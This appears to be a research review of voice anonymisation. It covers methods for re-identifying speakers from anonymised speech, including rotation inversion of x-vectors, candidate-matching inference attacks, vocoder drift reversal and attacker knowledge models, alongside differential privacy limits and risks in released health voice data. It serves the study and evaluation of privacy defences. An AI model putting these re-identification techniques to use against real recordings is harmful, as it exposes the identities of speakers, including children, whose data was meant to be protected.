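| Encoder, α = 0 | 10.9% | 46.3% | 23.07% | 19.38% / 26.46% |
| Encoder, α = 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 21.97% | 18.26% / 24.45% |
| Encoder, α = 2 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 19.56% | 16.26% / 22.45% |

Adversarial training appeared very effective on the closed-set test, where accuracy was 2.5%, or about a dozen correct answers out of 502, compared with two from guessing. But it slightly weakened protection on the open-set test, where new speakers became easier to recognise as α rose. All of the protection that remained on that test came from ordinary training for transcription.

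### Why a defeated classifier proves so little

A classifier's loss puts only a lower limit on how much φ reveals. Let Z be the speaker's identity, H(Z) the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at φ, and I(Z; φ) the information that φ carries about it. Then

I(Z; φ) ≥ H(Z) − L_spk

where L_spk is the average loss. For 251 equally likely speakers, H(Z) is log 251, or about 5.5. A classifier with a loss of 0.5 proves that φ carries at least 5.0 of that. A classifier with a loss of 5.5 proves nothing, because the limit is then zero and φ could still identify everyone in some form that this classifier cannot use.

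Adversarial training makes such hidden forms likely. Transcription depends on φ, so the encoder cannot discard everything, and any change that makes this branch worse at identifying speakers lowers the encoder's loss. The objective does not cover other classifiers or people outside the 251. The x-vector attacker is trained after the encoder is frozen, with a different network and many more speakers, and can learn whatever regularities remain.

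The paper leaves open which detail of the design was at fault. The branch learned to classify speakers rather than to verify them, which may have been the problem. It may also have been too small, 251 speakers may have been too few, or the right value of α may have been outside the range tested.

*Anonymizing Speech* used a stronger adversarial branch, an x-vector network trained on 1,417 speakers. Rounds of adversarial training alternated with rounds in which the branch could catch up. The branch's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 4.2%. The thesis then synthesised speech from the features in one fixed voice and trained a new attacker on that speech. On LibriSpeech, the EER was 8.7% without adversarial training and 7.8% with it. On VCTK, a collection of people reading short sentences, the EER was 10.8% without it and 11.8% with it.

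More speakers and a better-suited branch did not make the method work, though this experiment measured finished speech rather than the features. It also did not test other forms of the loss. The thesis suggests a loss that compares pairs of recordings, as verification does, or several different adversaries at once. Either might help, but showing this convincingly would again require training an attacker afterwards and testing it on new people.

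### Replacing the x-vector

Another approach assumes that identity is present and tries to replace it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker Anonymization Using X-vector and Neural Waveform Models*, split speech into a phoneme posteriorgram (the probability of each speech sound in each frame), a pitch curve and the speaker's x-vector. The system replaces the x-vector with an average of other people's, drawn from a pool of 7,325 speakers, and keeps the other two parts. One network turns the three parts into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns that into sound. The method assumes that the parts separate cleanly and that changing the x-vector is therefore enough to hide the speaker.

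With 100 randomly chosen speakers in the average, the EER rose from 2.11% to 29.65%. When Fang and colleagues took the content from the speech recogniser's last hidden layer instead of its output probabilities, the EER was only 23.20%, so the hidden layer evidently preserved more of the speaker's identity. It also preserved more of the words, with WERs of 10% to 30% across their settings, compared with 25% to 45% for the output probabilities.

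These figures assume an ignorant attacker, one who does not know that the speech was anonymised and compares it with ordinary recordings. The test had only 11 target speakers, and other recordings of the same 11 had helped to train the synthesiser. It showed that the voice changes, but it is harder to establish whether the change hides a speaker from an attacker who knows about it.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge adopted a version of this design as a baseline. The baseline ranks a pool of x-vectors by distance from the original speaker's, takes the 200 farthest, picks 100 of these at random and averages them to produce the pseudo-speaker's x-vector. This makes the new voice depend on the original one, even though choosing distant voices seems safe.

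### Undoing the replacement with a rotation

Champion, Thebaud and colleagues (2021), in *On the Invertibility of a Voice Privacy System Using Embedding Alignment*, attacked the 2020 version of this baseline. They supposed that anonymisation acts on x-vectors roughly like a rotation, which turns the whole cloud of points but keeps the distances between them. An attacker who has the system can anonymise some recordings and compute x-vectors before and after. With the originals as rows of a matrix A and the anonymised versions as rows of B, the attacker looks for the rotation W that minimises

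‖AW − B‖²

This is Procrustes analysis, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, the best W is UVᵀ. A rotation is easy to undo because its inverse is its transpose.

Suppose x-vectors had only two values, Ana's was (1, 0) and Ben's was (0.6, 0.8), and anonymisation rotated them by 90 degrees. A new recording of Ana that started at (0.96, 0.28) would come out at (−0.28, 0.96). Its cosine similarity is −0.28 to Ana's original and 0.60 to Ben's, so an ignorant attacker picks Ben. An attacker who has estimated the rotation can reverse it and recover (0.96, 0.28), which has a similarity of 0.96 to Ana's original and 0.80 to Ben's, so this attacker correctly picks Ana.

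Champion and colleagues also tried the attack without knowing which anonymised recording came from which original. They used an algorithm called Wasserstein-Procrustes, which alternates between estimating the pairing and computing the best rotation for that estimate. In the strongest versions of both attacks, they fitted separate rotations for women and men, reduced the x-vectors from 512 values to 70, and retrained the x-vector network on anonymised speech. The table compares these attacks with those defined by the challenge.

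| Attack | EER, women / men | Nearest original is the right speaker, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 49.0% / 42.6% | – |
| Enrolment anonymised, recogniser not retrained | 29.4% / 29.1% | – |
| Enrolment anonymised, recogniser retrained | 17.1% / 14.1% | – |
| Rotation from known pairs | 14.6% / 13.1% | 59.8% / 60.0% |
| Rotation without known pairs | 14.0% / 13.2% | 57.4% / 61.4% |
| Rotation fitted to the test recordings | 12.1% / 8.7% | 98.8% / 98.0% |

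To get the 60%, the researchers compared each restored x-vector with those of the original trial recordings, so the correct answer included the same recording that the system had anonymised. An outside attacker would normally have other recordings of the person, so the EERs, which use separate enrolment speech, are a better guide to that kind of attack. The last row is an upper limit for rotations, since the attacker there already has the original trial speech.

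The attack still reveals a weakness in the defence. If anonymisation were exactly a rotation, every pair of x-vectors would remain as similar as before, and an attacker with anonymised enrolment speech could identify speakers as accurately as from the original speech. The baseline was not an exact rotation, but it was close enough that applying a rotation undid much of its effect.

### An attack with no training

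*Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* (Bauer, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used the dependence on the original voice more directly. The attacker has anonymised recordings from one person, ordinary speech from each candidate on a list, and the anonymisation system with its pool. The attacker runs every candidate's speech through the system, computes an x-vector from each result, and names the candidate whose x-vector is nearest to the target's. This works because the system selects nearly the same 200 farthest voices for two recordings of one person. Only the random choice of 100 of those voices adds uncertainty, and averaging removes most of it.

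The attack uses an existing x-vector network and trains no new model. It is similar to the challenge's lazy-informed attack, in which the attacker anonymises the enrolment speech but keeps a recogniser trained on original speech. The table gives the accuracy with 29 candidates, where chance is 3.4%. The attacker's recordings of the target differ from the released ones, except in the last column, where the researchers gave the synthesiser the same pitch and content features for everyone.

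| How the system chooses the new x-vector | Distance attack | Trained classifier | Distance attack, pitch and content fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 96.7% | 70.1% | 100% |
| Average of 100 from the 200 farthest | 76.3% | 19.6% | 93% |
| Average of 100 from the 200 nearest | 77.6% | 20.2% | 93.1% |
| Average of 25 from the 50 farthest | 65.7% | 18.2% | 79.3% |
| Average of 100 from the whole pool | 46.3% | 18.0% | 3.5% |
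| One voice from the whole pool | 11.2% | 14.6% | 3.4% |

Bauer and colleagues' comparison is too limited to support their general conclusion that an attacker doesn't need to train a complex network. Their classifier scored only 70.1% on unaltered speech, probably because it had few recordings per person, so it was a weak attacker to begin with. It still did slightly better than the distance attack against a single random voice, and a well-trained recogniser could be much stronger. The comparison does show that knowing how a system picks its pseudo-speakers can help an attacker more than a mediocre network does.

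The two bottom rows matter more for designing defences. The attack identified 46.3% of people when the system averaged 100 voices drawn at random from the whole pool, even though those voices had no connection with the original speaker. Fixing the pitch and content features reduced the attack to guessing. These features, which the system had left unchanged on the assumption that they carried no identity, were enough to identify people by themselves.

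The researchers also tried leaving the target off the list half the time, with the attacker accepting the nearest candidate only if its distance fell below a threshold. This separated listed from unlisted targets far better than chance, and perfectly when the attacker held the same recordings that the system had anonymised. Accuracy declined as the list grew, then levelled off at around 20 candidates. The researchers did not test lists longer than 29.

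### Vocoder drift

The synthesised voice may also differ from the one the system chose. In *Vocoder drift in x-vector-based speaker anonymization*, Panariello, Todisco and Evans (2023) studied a similar system, using ECAPA-TDNN to compute x-vectors. They compared the original x-vector, the replacement given to the vocoder, and the x-vector computed from the output speech. Vocoder drift is the distance between the last two.

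Distance here is one minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. The replacement lay 1.2 to 1.3 from the original. The output then lay 0.56 to 0.67 from the replacement with one vocoder, and 0.80 to 0.97 with the other two. So even if a designer picks a precise point for the pseudo-speaker, the system's output lands far from it.

Most of the apparent anonymity came from a side effect of the vocoder. Equal error rates were 0.17% to 1.13% with the original x-vectors, 2.51% to 5.59% with the replacements, and 14.5% to 31.0% after the vocoder. Research on better ways to choose the replacement had concentrated on the step that contributed least to anonymity.

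A side effect could still protect speakers if nobody could reverse it. To try to reverse it, Panariello and colleagues trained an ECAPA-TDNN to predict, from anonymised speech, the x-vector that had gone into the vocoder. The attacker can make training examples from any speech, without speaker labels, by running it through the system and recording the x-vector that enters the vocoder and the speech that comes out. The attacker then converts the enrolment speech to replacement x-vectors and compares those with the predictions.

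For women in VCTK and the vocoder with the least drift, the EER was 19.2% without retraining, 13.3% with a recogniser retrained on anonymised speech, and 7.53% with drift reversal. Drift reversal was the strongest attack in 5 of the 12 combinations of vocoder and test set. Retraining was strongest in most of the others, especially on LibriSpeech, where the EER for men with the same vocoder was 1.78% with retraining and 4.45% with drift reversal. Since neither method was reliably better, drift reversal is best treated as an additional attack to run.

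Panariello (2025), in *Voice Anonymization*, attributes the drift to a mismatch between the vocoder's inputs. The content features still carry cues to the original speaker while the x-vector represents someone else, and the vocoder mixes the two. This agrees with the results for randomly chosen voices. Panariello concludes that a system should not rely on altering the x-vector to hide the speaker's identity.

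### How much identity the content features carry

*Anonymizing Speech* tested how much speaker identity individual features carry by training an x-vector network on each one. Bottleneck features, taken from an inner layer of a speech recogniser, gave an EER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech. MFCCs, an ordinary description of the sound, gave 3.7%, so the bottleneck features identified speakers nearly as well even though they were supposed to hold only words. The pitch curve alone gave 19.6%. That figure may be too low for everyday speech, because LibriSpeech's audiobook readers keep a consistent style over a long session.

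The 6.7% is far below the 23.07% that Srivastava and colleagues found for their encoder. Their encoder may have removed more identity information, because it was first trained on 960 hours of speech, while the thesis's speech recogniser was trained on only about 100. But x-vector networks were designed for filterbanks, and one trained on unfamiliar features may recognise speakers less well. In the thesis, a simple x-vector design worked better with bottleneck features than a newer network did. Researchers should therefore try several speaker recognisers before attributing a high EER on an unusual feature to the feature itself.

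One remedy is to leave the features less room. Vector quantisation replaces each frame's vector h with the nearest entry in a small learned dictionary of prototypes e₁ to e_S:

q = the e_i that minimises ‖h − e_i‖²

With 64 prototypes, each frame's 256 continuous values are replaced by a single prototype, which can be encoded in six bits. The speech recogniser trains with this restriction, so the prototypes come to represent common speech sounds, and fine differences between speakers tend to disappear. The thesis combined these content features with one fixed target voice and trained an attacker on the resulting speech.

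| Content features | EER, LibriSpeech / VCTK | WER, LibriSpeech / VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| None (original speech) | 4.1% / 2.7% | 4.1% / 12.8% |
| Continuous | 8.7% / 10.8% | 6.9% / 19.1% |
| 256 prototypes | 16.2% / 22.9% | 9.9% / 24.1% |
| 64 prototypes | 21.1% / 30.0% | 12.4% / 29.1% |
| 64 prototypes, six times the training data | 20.0% / 32.5% | 6.7% / 16.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, continuous | 7.7% / 12.1% | 3.8% / 7.8% |
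| wav2vec 2.0, 48 prototypes | 17.5% / 28.0% | 4.5% / 10.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 48 prototypes, coarser pitch | 23.0% / 39.8% | 4.4% / 9.9% |

Smaller dictionaries hid more of the speaker's identity but lost more words. Better training recovered most of those words without making the speaker easier to identify. Features from wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised model like WavLM, made the words much clearer but, on their own, hid the speaker no better than ordinary features did.

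The last row shows that one leak can mask another, so removing one feature at a time from a leaky system can easily make every feature look harmless. In an earlier system with continuous content features, shifting the pitch or reducing it to a few levels barely changed the EER on LibriSpeech, which suggested that pitch was harmless. Once quantisation had reduced the leak through the content, rounding the pitch to 16 levels raised the EER on VCTK from 28.0% to 39.8%.

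Newer systems still leak identity in this way. In *LiveAnon*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the content features of two systems built for live conversation. They trained a logistic regression to pick the speaker from 40, using the mean and standard deviation of the features over each utterance. It was right for 28.75% of utterances with the hidden features of a current speech recogniser and 32.5% with the content features of an earlier system, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A classifier this simple may miss much of the identity information, but this was a closed-set test with a few recordings per person, so the room or the microphone could have contributed to the result.

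The speech recogniser's features also carried more emotion. A similar classifier scored 55.17% at recognising emotion from them, compared with 39.95% from the earlier system's features. Features can therefore carry less identity without carrying less emotion, but neither system's features were free of identity.

### What differential privacy guarantees

All of these results depend on the attacks that somebody tried. Differential privacy offers a limit on every possible attack by adding random noise in a controlled way. In its usual form, for any two inputs s and s′ that the method should make hard to tell apart, and any set O of possible outputs, a mechanism M must satisfy

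Pr[M(s) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(s′) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means the output reveals little about which input produced it. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under the other.

*Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* applied the idea by adding noise to both the pitch and the content features. *Anonymizing Speech* adapted the method and needed an ε of 100,000 or more for the content features to keep the speech usable. The limit on the ratio is then at least e^100,000, a number with more than 43,000 digits, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The noise still had a measurable effect. At ε = 130,000, the EER on VCTK was 33.4% with a WER of 9.9%, but the WER on LibriSpeech was 21.0%. As with quantisation, this protection is empirical, and a stronger attacker could reduce it.

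Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues (2026), in *DP-VOXLET*, add noise only to the speaker embedding and leave the content alone. This allows a much stronger formal guarantee at little cost to the words. The system first scales down any embedding longer than a limit U, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = U/μ

where a smaller μ means more noise and more privacy. Ordinary embeddings produce garbled speech after so much noise. The researchers therefore trained a network that compresses them to a few values and maps any such values back to a plausible voice, and the noise goes into the compressed form.

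The guarantee is a limit on the attacker's two error rates. If the attacker's false acceptance rate is α (a rate here, not a training weight), the false rejection rate is at least

G(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the two rates equal gives α = Φ(−μ/2), so no attacker should get an EER below Φ(−μ/2). For μ = 1 this is 30.9%, rather than the figure of around 35% in the paper.

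The limit is weaker than this because the noise is scaled to a distance of U, while two embeddings of length U can lie up to 2U apart if they point in opposite directions. Allowing for this worst case doubles μ, and the lowest possible EER becomes Φ(−μ). The table compares both limits with the EERs that Ngong and colleagues measured using the 2024 challenge's attacker, which retrains on anonymised speech.

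| μ | Lowest EER by the formula | Lowest EER allowing for distance 2U | Measured EER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 37.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% | 3.4% |

The highest measured EER, 41.2%, is good by the standards of the challenge, where only 6 of 36 submissions exceeded 40%. But under the guarantee, no attack at μ = 0.1 should bring the EER below 46.0%, even on the cautious reading, and an ordinary recogniser did. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the measurements come from a single run with few speakers, but it is more likely that one of the guarantee's assumptions is false.

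Ngong and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the content features reveal nothing about the speaker, and that nobody can prove this for a trained network. They judge the leakage to be minimal in practice, but their results suggest otherwise. Even when they added more noise to the embedding, the EER rose no higher than 41.2%, short of the 50% expected from guessing. This would be expected if the remaining clues to identity bypass the noise.

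The guarantee also covers only one utterance at a time. If a system draws fresh noise for each of n recordings by the same person, and the attacker knows they share a speaker, the standard rule for combining guarantees replaces μ with μ√n. A hundred recordings at μ = 0.1 are then only as safe as one at μ = 1. Reusing one noisy embedding for all the recordings avoids this, but it gives the person a consistent voice that makes them easy to link. Neither choice protects against clues in the words or speaking style, which the proof does not cover.

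### Spectrograms and measurements in health data

Holders of medical recordings often share features instead of audio, which they consider too sensitive. Bridge2AI-Voice does this for adults, and access to the recordings themselves requires institutional sign-off, according to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026). The project's separate children's dataset covers 41,831 recordings from 656 participants aged 2 to 17. PhysioNet describes the data released from it, such as spectrograms, as "considered low risk".

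For recognising speakers, though, a spectrogram is nearly equivalent to audio. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* reports that version 3.0.0 of the adult data, with 833 participants, has mel spectrograms with 60 bands. The original x-vector network used fewer than half as many. An attacker can feed these spectrograms to a recogniser almost unchanged, without reconstructing a voice.

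Speech can also be reconstructed from model updates, even when these are all that devices send each other while training a shared model. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) recovered features of 400 speech samples from such updates, turned them into sound, and used ECAPA-TDNN to compare the result with the original. Speech rebuilt from mel spectrograms passed as the same speaker 90% of the time, while speech rebuilt from MFCCs rarely did.

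Releasing MFCCs can still expose a speaker's identity. The rebuilt speech was a poor match for a recogniser trained on natural recordings, but an attacker can skip the rebuilding and train on the MFCCs directly, which gave an EER of 3.7% in *Anonymizing Speech*. The pitch curves that the Bridge2AI project releases for free speech can also expose identity. Nobody could reconstruct a voice from pitch alone, but it still gave an EER of 19.6% on audiobooks.

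Version 3.0.0 also includes phoneme posteriorgrams with 40 classes of sound. The comparison by Fang and colleagues suggests that these reveal less about the speaker than a recogniser's hidden layers. They could still reveal something, because the attacker in that test knew nothing of the anonymisation and had no recogniser trained on the posteriorgrams. The children may be harder to recognise, and their EER therefore higher, since most recognisers are trained on adult voices and a child's voice changes with age. Checking this would require training a recogniser on children's speech in the released format and testing it on recordings made months apart.

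## Deciding what the attacker is assumed to know

The same anonymised recordings can look safe against one attacker and almost unprotected against another. Much depends on what the attacker knows about the anonymisation and how much work they put into using that knowledge. Most published tests use one or more of four attackers.

| Attacker | Knows | Speech the attacker anonymises | Retrains the recogniser? |
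|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Nothing about the anonymisation | None | No |
| Lazy-informed | The system, but not the pseudo-speaker chosen for each trial | Enrolment | No |
| Semi-informed | The same as the lazy-informed attacker | Enrolment and training | Yes |
| Informed | The system and the exact settings or pseudo-speaker for each trial | Enrolment and training, with matching settings | Yes |

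The semi-informed attacker differs from the lazy-informed one only in the extra effort of retraining the recogniser on anonymised speech. Champion and colleagues found that this retraining improved the attacker's results.

Papers don't use these names consistently. *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization* (2020) uses "semi-ignorant" for an attacker who anonymises only the enrolment speech, listed in the table as lazy-informed. *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses "informed" for the table's semi-informed attacker and "semi-informed" for one who has only an older version of the system. Anyone comparing two papers should check which speech the attacker anonymised and whether the recogniser was retrained.

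Attackers are named for what they are assumed to know, not for how skilled they are. The VoicePrivacy Challenge's 2026 attacker knows no more than its 2024 attacker did, but Miao and colleagues call it the strongest so far because its recogniser is first trained on about 9,000 hours of converted speech.

### The argument against secrecy

According to Srivastava and colleagues, every earlier study of voice anonymisation had assumed an ignorant attacker. A high EER in such a study may mean only that the attacker hasn't found out how the system works. Security researchers long ago rejected this kind of protection, known as security by obscurity. An attacker can inspect the code on a user's device or read an open-source version. A leak is also hard to repair, since nobody can recall recordings that are already public.

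Cryptographers publish the cipher and keep only a key secret. In voice anonymisation, the closest equivalent to a key is the random choice of pseudo-speaker, which Bauer and colleagues suggest treating as if it came from a secret key. But unlike a ciphertext, which is unreadable without its key, anonymised speech can carry traces of the original voice whichever pseudo-speaker the system chose. Keeping the choice secret therefore doesn't protect the speaker from an attacker who can use those traces directly.

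### Three conversion methods and three ways to choose a target

Srivastava and colleagues tested how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. In their scenario, users convert their speech on their own devices before sending it to a public database. The attackers trained their recognisers on 460 hours of LibriSpeech from 1,172 other people. On unaltered speech, the equal error rate (EER) was 4.31% with x-vectors and 4.61% with i-vectors.

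All three methods turn the user's voice into a target voice, which is the pseudo-speaker under another name.

VoiceMask stretches and squeezes the frequency axis. If ω is a frequency, on a scale where π is the highest in the recording, the new frequency is

ω′ = f + β[ f/π − (f/π)² ], where f = ω + 2 arctan[ α sin ω / (1 − α cos ω) ]

The system draws α and β at random within limits that keep the speech intelligible. With α = 0.09 and β = 0, energy at 4,000 Hz moves to about 4,460 Hz in a recording that extends to 8,000 Hz. VoiceMask applies one such warp to the whole utterance and shifts the pitch to match another speaker's.

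The second method adapts vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN), which compensates for differences in the length of speakers' throats and mouths. It sorts each speaker's frames into eight classes of similar sounds, pairs each class with the closest class from the target speaker, and finds the warp that aligns the two. The warp therefore changes from sound to sound.

The third method, disentanglement, uses a neural network with two encoders. One captures what stays constant through an utterance, assumed to be the speaker, and the other captures what changes, assumed to be the content. A decoder then combines the user's content encoding with the target's speaker encoding.

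The researchers also varied how the target voice was chosen. A fixed target gives everyone the same voice. A per-speaker target gives each person one randomly drawn voice for all their recordings. With a per-utterance target, the system draws again for every recording. Both kinds of random draw used a pool of 100 voices. The semi-informed attacker knew the method, the pool and the rule for choosing, but had to make new draws.

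The table gives the EERs with x-vectors. The word error rate comes from a speech recogniser trained on the converted speech; the rate on unaltered speech was 9.4%.

| Conversion | Target | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Informed | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceMask | Per utterance | 28.69% | – | 5.01% | 18.1% |
| VTLN | Fixed | 24.27% | 12.84% | 4.71% | 19.8% |
| VTLN | Per speaker | 30.99% | 23.37% | 3.91% | 18.4% |
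| VTLN | Per utterance | 27.38% | 6.32% | 6.32% | 15.9% |
| Disentanglement | Fixed | 27.68% | 13.64% | 4.71% | 41.5% |
| Disentanglement | Per speaker | 32.20% | 43.03% | 0.20% | 23.7% |
| Disentanglement | Per utterance | 30.59% | 5.42% | 5.52% | 115.1% |

No method offered much protection against the informed attacker, whose EERs were close to the 4.31% for unaltered speech and sometimes below it. The paper's conclusion that conversion can protect identity completely if the attacker knows nothing about it holds only for the older recogniser, which uses i-vectors. With i-vectors, the ignorant attacker's EER was between 47% and 51% in six of the seven rows. With x-vectors it was never above 32.20%, so even this attacker can do much better than guess.

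The preliminary experiments included attackers who converted the enrolment speech without retraining. These attackers did much worse than those who retrained, so the paper leaves out their results.

### A new target for every utterance

In the last row of the table, the ignorant attacker compares natural enrolment speech with converted trials, using a recogniser that has only processed natural speech. The conversion changes many of the cues this recogniser relies on, and the EER is 30.59%.

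The semi-informed attacker trains a recogniser on converted speech labelled with the original speakers. Each training speaker appears in many different target voices, so the target voice doesn't help predict the label, and the network has to rely on whatever the conversion left of the original speaker. It also learns to match one person across two different voices, as it must when the attacker compares enrolment speech with a trial. The EER falls to 5.42%.

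Knowing the actual targets doesn't help the attacker, because the system chose them without regard to who was speaking. The informed attacker's EER of 5.52% differs from the semi-informed attacker's by about one same-speaker pair.

The 115.1% word error rate means the speech recogniser made more errors than there were words in the speech, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. This version of the system obscured the words far more than the speaker's identity.

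### One target per speaker

When each speaker is assigned one target voice, the informed attacker's EER is 0.20%, far lower than on natural speech. This attacker knows which target voice each person received and converts that person's enrolment speech to the same voice. If Ana's trials are in voice 17, her enrolment speech is too, and most other people are in other voices. The target voice therefore identifies her more clearly than her natural voice would.

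Srivastava and colleagues take the informed attacker's success as a sign that the converted speech still contains speaker information. The 0.20% doesn't show this, since a conversion that completely erased the original voice could give the same figure. The 5.42% with per-utterance targets is much better evidence, because the target voice couldn't have helped the attacker in that case.

The semi-informed attacker has to guess which target voice each speaker was given. If Ana's trials use voice 17, but the attacker assigns voice 62 to her enrolment speech and voice 17 to Ben's, Ana's trials sound like Ben's enrolment speech. A recogniser that ignored the target voice could cope with this, but the attacker's training data also has one target per speaker, so the recogniser learns to rely on the target. With 1,172 training speakers and 100 targets, recognising the target narrows the answer to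 about 12 people. This shortcut doesn't help with new speakers who have new targets, and the EER is 43.03%.

The ignorant attacker did better, at 32.20%, because a recogniser trained on natural speech could not have learned the shortcut and still picked up some of the remaining traces of the original voice. More knowledge made the attack worse only because the attacker used it badly. With VTLN, the semi-informed attacker still beat the ignorant one, scoring 23.37% against 30.99%, perhaps because warping leaves more of the original voice for the network to learn from.

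Srivastava and colleagues read the high semi-informed EERs as evidence that per-speaker targets protect people well. They didn't test the same speech against a recogniser trained on per-utterance targets. Given the 5.42% in the last row, that recogniser would probably have achieved an EER far below 43.03%.

### Why attackers now train on per-utterance targets

Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, ran that kind of test on a newer system, which rebuilds speech from a phonetic transcript. They anonymised the test speech with one pseudo-speaker per person. A recogniser trained on speech anonymised in the same way had an EER of 44.78%, but when they trained it on speech with a new pseudo-speaker for every utterance, the EER on the same test speech fell to 27.31%. The ordinary version of the system, which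 also uses a new pseudo-speaker for every utterance, gave an EER of 27.05%. The extra protection that per-speaker pseudo-speakers seemed to give therefore came entirely from the attacker's poor training.

The attacker wants training data in which the pseudo-speaker carries no information about the speaker label, whatever rule the anonymisation system used to choose pseudo-speakers for the released recordings. Imitating the system as exactly as possible is therefore not always the best attack.

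A system can also assign voices per speaker without being designed to. Panariello and colleagues examined one that passes each utterance's speaker embedding through a fixed mathematical function to get the pseudo-speaker. Two recordings of one person have similar embeddings, so they are given similar voices. The system's evaluation assumed an attacker who retrained the function, and against that attacker the EER was 40.80%. It fell to 10.38% when the attacker instead chose pseudo-speakers at random for the training data.

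*Anonymizing Speech* reports a similar drop in EER for a rule that averages voices from a randomly chosen cluster. For men, the EER was 39.2% when the attacker's training data followed the same rule, and 20.9% when each training utterance got one random speaker's voice.

The thesis also proposes computing the EER from the pseudo-speakers' x-vectors alone, which needs no synthesis. Random speakers and a single fixed speaker both give 50%, as expected. The challenge's old rule, which averages voices from among those farthest from the original, gives 4.8%, so even a perfect converter would produce speech that an attacker could link.

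Once the attacker trains properly, what matters is how much of the original voice gets through the conversion, and the choice between a fixed voice and a random one matters little. In the thesis, the EER for men was 22.4% with a fixed voice and 21.6% with a random speaker for each utterance. The thesis also reports results for 40 fixed voices, with the attacker retrained for each. The EERs averaged 11.6% for women and 10.6% for men, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 points, so no voice was clearly the best disguise.

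Giving every speaker the same voice leaves the attacker no assignment to discover, but it makes everyone in a conversation sound alike. Giving each speaker their own voice keeps a conversation easy to follow, but it also lets an attacker link all of a person's recordings and pool them. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) assumed per-speaker voices, with a different pseudo-speaker for the same person's enrolment speech. If the voice is chosen separately for each utterance, the pseudo-speaker, at least, no longer links the recordings. Since 2024 the challenge has required systems to treat each utterance independently, though Tomashenko and colleagues also allow one voice for everybody.

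### Which attacker is realistic

An attacker literally ignorant of the anonymisation is implausible for any dataset whose documentation mentions it. But many people who know about the anonymisation might have no access to the system, and they would have to attack in much the same way. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) assumes an attacker of this kind. There are also practical reasons to use weak attackers. Bakari and colleagues used only the ignorant and lazy-informed attackers because these let them compare existing recognisers without retraining any.

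*Anonymizing Speech* considers the semi-informed attacker the most realistic because people should anonymise speech before sharing it, which requires the system to be publicly available. This argument is good for a phone app but weaker for a hospital that runs the system on its own server. Even then, the attacker may not need the software. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) gave participants original and anonymised training speech, and included the software only when it was available. An attacker could collect similar material from any service that anonymises recordings on request.

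An attacker without the exact anonymisation system does worse, but how much worse varies a lot. Panariello and colleagues trained attackers on altered versions of three systems. Changing the vocoder in the transcript-based system raised the EER only from 27.05% to 28.11%. In another system, changing the network that extracts the content raised it from 34.34% to 43.71%.

Vauquier and colleagues found that a smaller difference between the system the attacker trained on and the one actually used could greatly reduce the attacker's accuracy. They used the challenge's x-vector baseline on Common Voice, a large public collection of volunteers' recordings, and counted how often the attacker's closest match was the right person. With 20 candidates and one utterance per target, an attacker trained on the exact system was right 77% of the time, compared with 82% on original speech. The accuracy of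 an attacker trained on the previous version, which differed only in how it synthesised the speech, was close to chance. With 30 utterances per target, even the less informed attackers did better than chance. Secrecy can therefore make an attack harder, but a data holder can't know in advance how much it will help or for how long.

Researchers have mostly dismissed the informed attacker. *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient* (2020) leaves it out as unlikely, and *VoxAnon* (2026) treats the semi-informed attacker as the worst case because nobody could realistically obtain a random assignment of voices. This is reasonable if the system draws a new voice for every utterance and keeps no record, though the assignment would then hardly help an attacker.

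A report can't assume that the attacker doesn't know a fixed voice, because the attacker can hear it in every recording or find it in the software. The semi-informed EERs of 12.84% and 13.64% in the 2019 table come from an attacker who trained with the wrong fixed voice, so the 4.71% EER is a better guide to the risk.

Per-speaker voices are also less safe than the dismissal suggests. If Ana says her full name in one recording, anyone who hears it learns which pseudo-speaker is hers and can use software to look for the same voice elsewhere. In *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which target voice an anonymised utterance used. It was wrong only 4% of the time for one system with 100 target voices, and 60% of the time for another with 247, which is still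 far better than guessing.

### The case for the worst case, and against it

The main reason to test against the strongest attacker is that a release is permanent. The data holder has to guard against everyone who may ever download the recordings, including people with better recognisers and a leaked copy of the system. Attackers can also retrain easily, since the speech they need is public. Srivastava and colleagues point out that finding the best attacker with a given level of knowledge is hard, so any test is likely to miss stronger attacks. Assuming that the attacker knows a lot partly makes up for this.

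Testing against a well-informed attacker also measures anonymisation more reliably. If the recogniser has fully adapted to the anonymisation system, a rise in EER is more likely to reflect better anonymisation than a recogniser poorly matched to the anonymised speech. For this reason, *Anonymizing Speech* considers the informed attacker useful, though it doubts that one exists.

Some defences weaken the attacker instead. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) uses noise designed to spoil the attacker's attempt to anonymise the enrolment speech, so that speech no longer matches the trials. This may stop real attacks, but presumably only when the attacker's recordings contain the noise, which an old podcast would not.

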